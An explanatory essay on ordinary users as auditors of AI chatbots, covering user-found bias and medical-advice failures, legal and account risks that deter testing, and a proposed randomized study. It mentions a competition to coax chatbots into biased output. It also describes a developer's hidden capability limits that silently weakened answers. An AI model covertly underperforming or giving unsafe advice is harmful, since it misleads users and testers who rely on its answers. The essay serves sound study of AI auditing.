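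Shen and colleagues argue that users catch such problems because they know things about their own lives that a testing team doesn't. One team spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software, but learned after release that it labeled mosques and synagogues as churches. A Persian speaker noticed that Google Translate turned condolences addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon, into congratulations.

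These cases show what users can find, but not how often their complaints are right. Shen and colleagues found the cases by searching news and social media, so most were audits that had attracted attention. Several of the "everyday" users were professors or programmers who happened to run into a problem.

A competition later invited people with little technical background to get chatbots to produce biased content. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024) reran the entries, dropped those that didn't consistently produce biased answers, and sorted the rest into eight kinds of bias.

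### What users find that builders miss

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 87 college educators who built chatbots during an online course. Students and staff later held 902 conversations with 36 of these chatbots. The builders had already tried 91 percent of the ordinary uses that came up. Users also tried to misuse the chatbots, for example by getting them to write assignments, but the builders had tested only 6 of the 23 combinations of chatbot and misuse.

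Giving away answers accounted for 38 percent of the failures in users' conversations with the chatbots, compared with 4 percent in the builders' own. In 92 percent of these cases, the builder had told the chatbot not to give direct answers but evidently hadn't made sure the instruction worked. The users presumably wanted the answers and weren't trying to test the chatbots. A large AI developer with a professional red team probably misses less than a teacher does, but it also has far more users to anticipate.

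Developers could learn more from users by asking what they wanted and whether they got it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 26 college students answer these questions about their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. The students' satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, yet by their own accounts 23.1 percent of the tasks had failed. A thumbs-up button would have missed many of these failures. The students chose which conversations to report, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

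Some AI failures appear only when real people use the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. AI models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, and did worse than a control group that used web searches or their own knowledge. Many users left out symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures well. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

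Lay auditors have blind spots too, and are better at raising a suspicion of bias than at ruling it out. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models play characters who differed in race, gender or politics, and recorded where their decisions diverged. They asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved review. One participant objected that the characters' behavior at a fishing tournament made Native Americans look less sociable than Hispanic people, a case that an expert looking for bias in hiring or medicine would not have considered. But when female characters were quicker to raise an alarm about a stranger, one participant saw a stereotype and another thought it was realistic.

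### A dangerous answer in Nepali

Suppose a home care worker in Columbus, Ohio, asks a chatbot in Nepali about a client with a sudden, severe headache. The chatbot tells her to let him rest in a dark room. She calls an ambulance anyway, and the hospital finds bleeding around his brain.

She and her client are invented, but the mistake is realistic. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of such a bleed in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), the physicians grading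 chatbots called an answer unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. By that definition, hers was clearly unsafe.

That evening she asks the same question in 20 new chats in Nepali and 20 in English. The chatbot recommends rest in seven of the Nepali chats and one of the English ones. If language made no difference, a gap this large would happen by chance about one time in 23. This is decent evidence that the chatbot's advice depends on the language, and she needed no training to collect it.

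The developer may still fail to reproduce it. Her chatbot may remember from earlier conversations that she works in care, and answer her differently than it would a stranger. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which, because of personalization, identical prompts got different answers in real users' sessions than from the bare model. An engineer who tries her question on the bare model might see nothing wrong, even though her report was honest.

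She has not bypassed any safeguard. But her complaint is convincing because she asked forty times, and that repetition may count as the "unsolicited safety testing" that OpenAI's policy forbids.

She now wants to warn other people.

| Approach | What she can do | What gets in her way |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Post the chats that night, since they contain nothing an attacker could use | She has few followers and has to protect her client's privacy |
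| Private reporting with protection | Rely on a promise that covers anyone who tests in good faith | Few companies clearly offer one for this kind of flaw, and advance registration would require an institution |
| Rules set by the developer | Press the thumbs-down button or send an email | Nobody has to reply, and the private bounties are for selected applicants testing for weapons |
| Government involvement | Write to CERT/CC | It mainly handles security vulnerabilities, and bad medical advice isn't obviously one |

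FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, accepts reports from anyone, but ordinary users would have to know it exists. They also have no legal department to ask whether their testing and reporting are allowed, and are unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out.

She will probably post a warning in a Facebook group for Nepali-speaking care workers, which is a good choice. The reasons for an embargo on a weapons jailbreak don't apply here. Her readers can protect their clients immediately by not trusting the chatbot about headaches, so asking her to wait 90 days would be wrong.

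### Who says they have held back

The best evidence that fear deters testing comes from surveys and interviews with professionals. Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists. About half had received a legal threat, and 44 percent said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work. Yet 63 percent of those who received legal threats didn't retract or change anything. The respondents volunteered, so people who had received threats may have been more likely to answer.

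Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 American and British researchers who had faced legal risk, covering 130 projects and incidents. According to the summary *Above the Parapets*, some had abandoned projects or withdrawn talks, and others kept the flaws they found to themselves. Three said they had been offered "life-changing money" for their silence and for flaws they had found but not published. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, quote a researcher who emailed people about a security incident, after which armed police turned up. Because Park and Thomas chose people who had faced legal risk, the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

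None of this research sampled ordinary chatbot users. The nearest first-hand account is Tim Boucher's statement to the Copyright Office, *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*. Boucher, an artist who also works in online safety, found that a major image generator reliably produced nude images of people without their consent. The company had no disclosure program, bounty or private contact for reporting such problems, so Boucher published the finding. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced it and wrote an article, and the company suspended Boucher's account without explaining why or allowing an appeal. A second journalist found that the generator still made the images.

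Boucher then stopped testing, partly out of fear that opening a second account to check whether the problem had been fixed would violate copyright law. The Copyright Office later concluded that it probably wouldn't. But such a fear deters people just as much when it is mistaken, and people without a lawyer are more likely to be mistaken.

An open letter and companies' rules provide weaker evidence. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) pointed the Copyright Office to the letter, which had called for a safe harbor and said that legal risk was discouraging research. The signatures show that many people in the field believe this, but not how many gave up a project. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the terms of many AI tools discourage the study of flaws and that some researchers have been told to redact findings.

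### Lawsuits, accounts and public attacks

People may hold back for several reasons, and each would need a different remedy.

Research on social media gives some idea of how much fear of lawsuits matters compared with loss of access. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academics and civil society researchers about X in 2023, at Reuters' request. Dang reported for the agency that a majority feared X would sue them. The Japan Times (2023) reported the finding that researchers had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers* breaks this down into 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 researchers who switched to other platforms.

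The researchers attributed these losses to X's limits on data, including the end of free academic access to a tool that supplied about 10 million tweets a month. Many feared being sued, but only the loss of access demonstrably stopped their studies. If AI testing is similar, a promise not to close accounts may protect more research than a promise not to sue.

Testers also risk losing their accounts, which can be worth more to them than the test. Boucher (2024), in *Quoting Knight Columbia on the Need for Safe Harbor*, passes on the argument that this risk alone may dissuade researchers who depend on their accounts for other work. The argument is an inference from companies' rules, but it seems sound, and it applies to ordinary users too. The home care worker may have two years of conversations in her account, and she gets nothing for finding a flaw.

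Neither promise would protect her from strangers. In a 2025 report by the same coalition, nearly 70 percent of respondents said they had faced threats to their safety because of their work, according to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* counts 91 survey responses. The respondents study technology professionally, often on political subjects, so a care worker's risk is probably much lower. She is more likely to be mocked for asking a chatbot about a headache. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents said they had avoided threats by staying anonymous or publishing under their organization's name. She could use a pseudonym, but she has no organization to publish under.

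### Why the effect may be small

There are good reasons to doubt that fear deters many people. Users constantly post embarrassing and harmful chatbot answers. The jailbreaking forum that Reddit closed had many members, and Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that attempts to get around refusals are common. Well-documented bans for mere criticism are rare. Boucher and Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, had both tested a company's model and published the results. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says that the 2024 request for a copyright exemption failed partly because there was too little evidence that the law deterred testers.

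These points are convincing for casual complaints. Someone who posts a screenshot of a ridiculous answer risks almost nothing. Fear is more likely to stop people at the next step, when they would have to repeat a forbidden request forty times or check whether a repair worked. Boucher published the original finding knowing it might break the company's terms, and gave up only when it was time to test again. The number of complaints online could therefore stay high while fewer of them come with good evidence. Counting posts also misses the people who decide not to test.

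### Limits that users couldn't see

A user's test is informative only if the model is answering as it normally would. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits on its effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, according to a passage in its 319-page safety document quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explains that users would get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. On cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable showed a notice when it switched to a weaker model.

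Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes it admitting that it was still unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". The next day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed this but would have preferred no such limits.

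Few lay auditors would have run into these limits, which applied to about three requests in 10,000, probably none of them about headaches or job applications. But the limits would have misled anyone trying to find out how much Fable could speed up AI development, which outsiders have good reason to ask. A tester would have seen a poor answer and concluded that the model was bad at the work, and asking forty times wouldn't have corrected that impression if the limit applied every time.

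The best argument for hiding a model's limits is that people can't easily work around something they don't notice. A developer could keep part of that benefit by marking every weakened answer without explaining what triggered the limit. The mark would help abusers a little, but without it users can't tell a weak model from a restricted one.

Critics knew about Fable's limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) warned that, after such a hostile reception, a company might impose similar limits without disclosing them.

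### How to measure what deters people

People who are surveyed about whether fear has changed their behavior may not know the answer. Researchers could instead offer protection to some users and not others, then compare how they behave. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on chatbot users.

Researchers could recruit 1,400 adults who already pay for a chatbot and ask them to use it to plan the care of a fictional patient. With the developer's cooperation, the chatbot would sometimes give a dangerous dose for a medicine that doesn't exist. Every participant would have a chance to notice the flaw, and nobody could be hurt by it. For each of the four offers below, the researchers would separately pick a random half of the participants to receive it.

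| Offer | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A promise not to sue over testing | Fear of lawsuits |
| A promise not to close or limit the account | Fear of losing access |
| A way to report and publish under a pseudonym | Fear of public attack |
| A link to a reporting form | Not knowing where to report |

For each offer, the researchers would compare the 700 people who got it with the 700 who didn't. If 10 percent of people report the flaw without the offer and 15 percent with it, a study this size would have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could also use the developer's records to count how many times each person repeated the question, which matters if fear mainly discourages careful checking.

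The same records could show whether people with a protected account make more dangerous requests, which would be a modest first step in measuring the risk of misuse. But a sample of 1,400 would include too few would-be abusers, if any, for researchers to learn much about the worst cases.

Participants who know that researchers are watching may feel safer than they would alone, so the experiment could underestimate fear. If an ethics board agreed, the researchers could reduce this problem by describing the study as one about care planning and explaining the planted flaw afterwards. Independent researchers should hold the data and be free to publish it, because the developer might dislike the result.

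Without a developer's help, researchers could compare the change in reports after a company adopts a safe harbor with the trend at companies without one. This would be cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret because the company would probably advertise its safe harbor, and the publicity alone could bring in more reports.

If the link to the form raised reporting more than any of the promises did, developers could get many more reports by putting that link beside the thumbs-down button.
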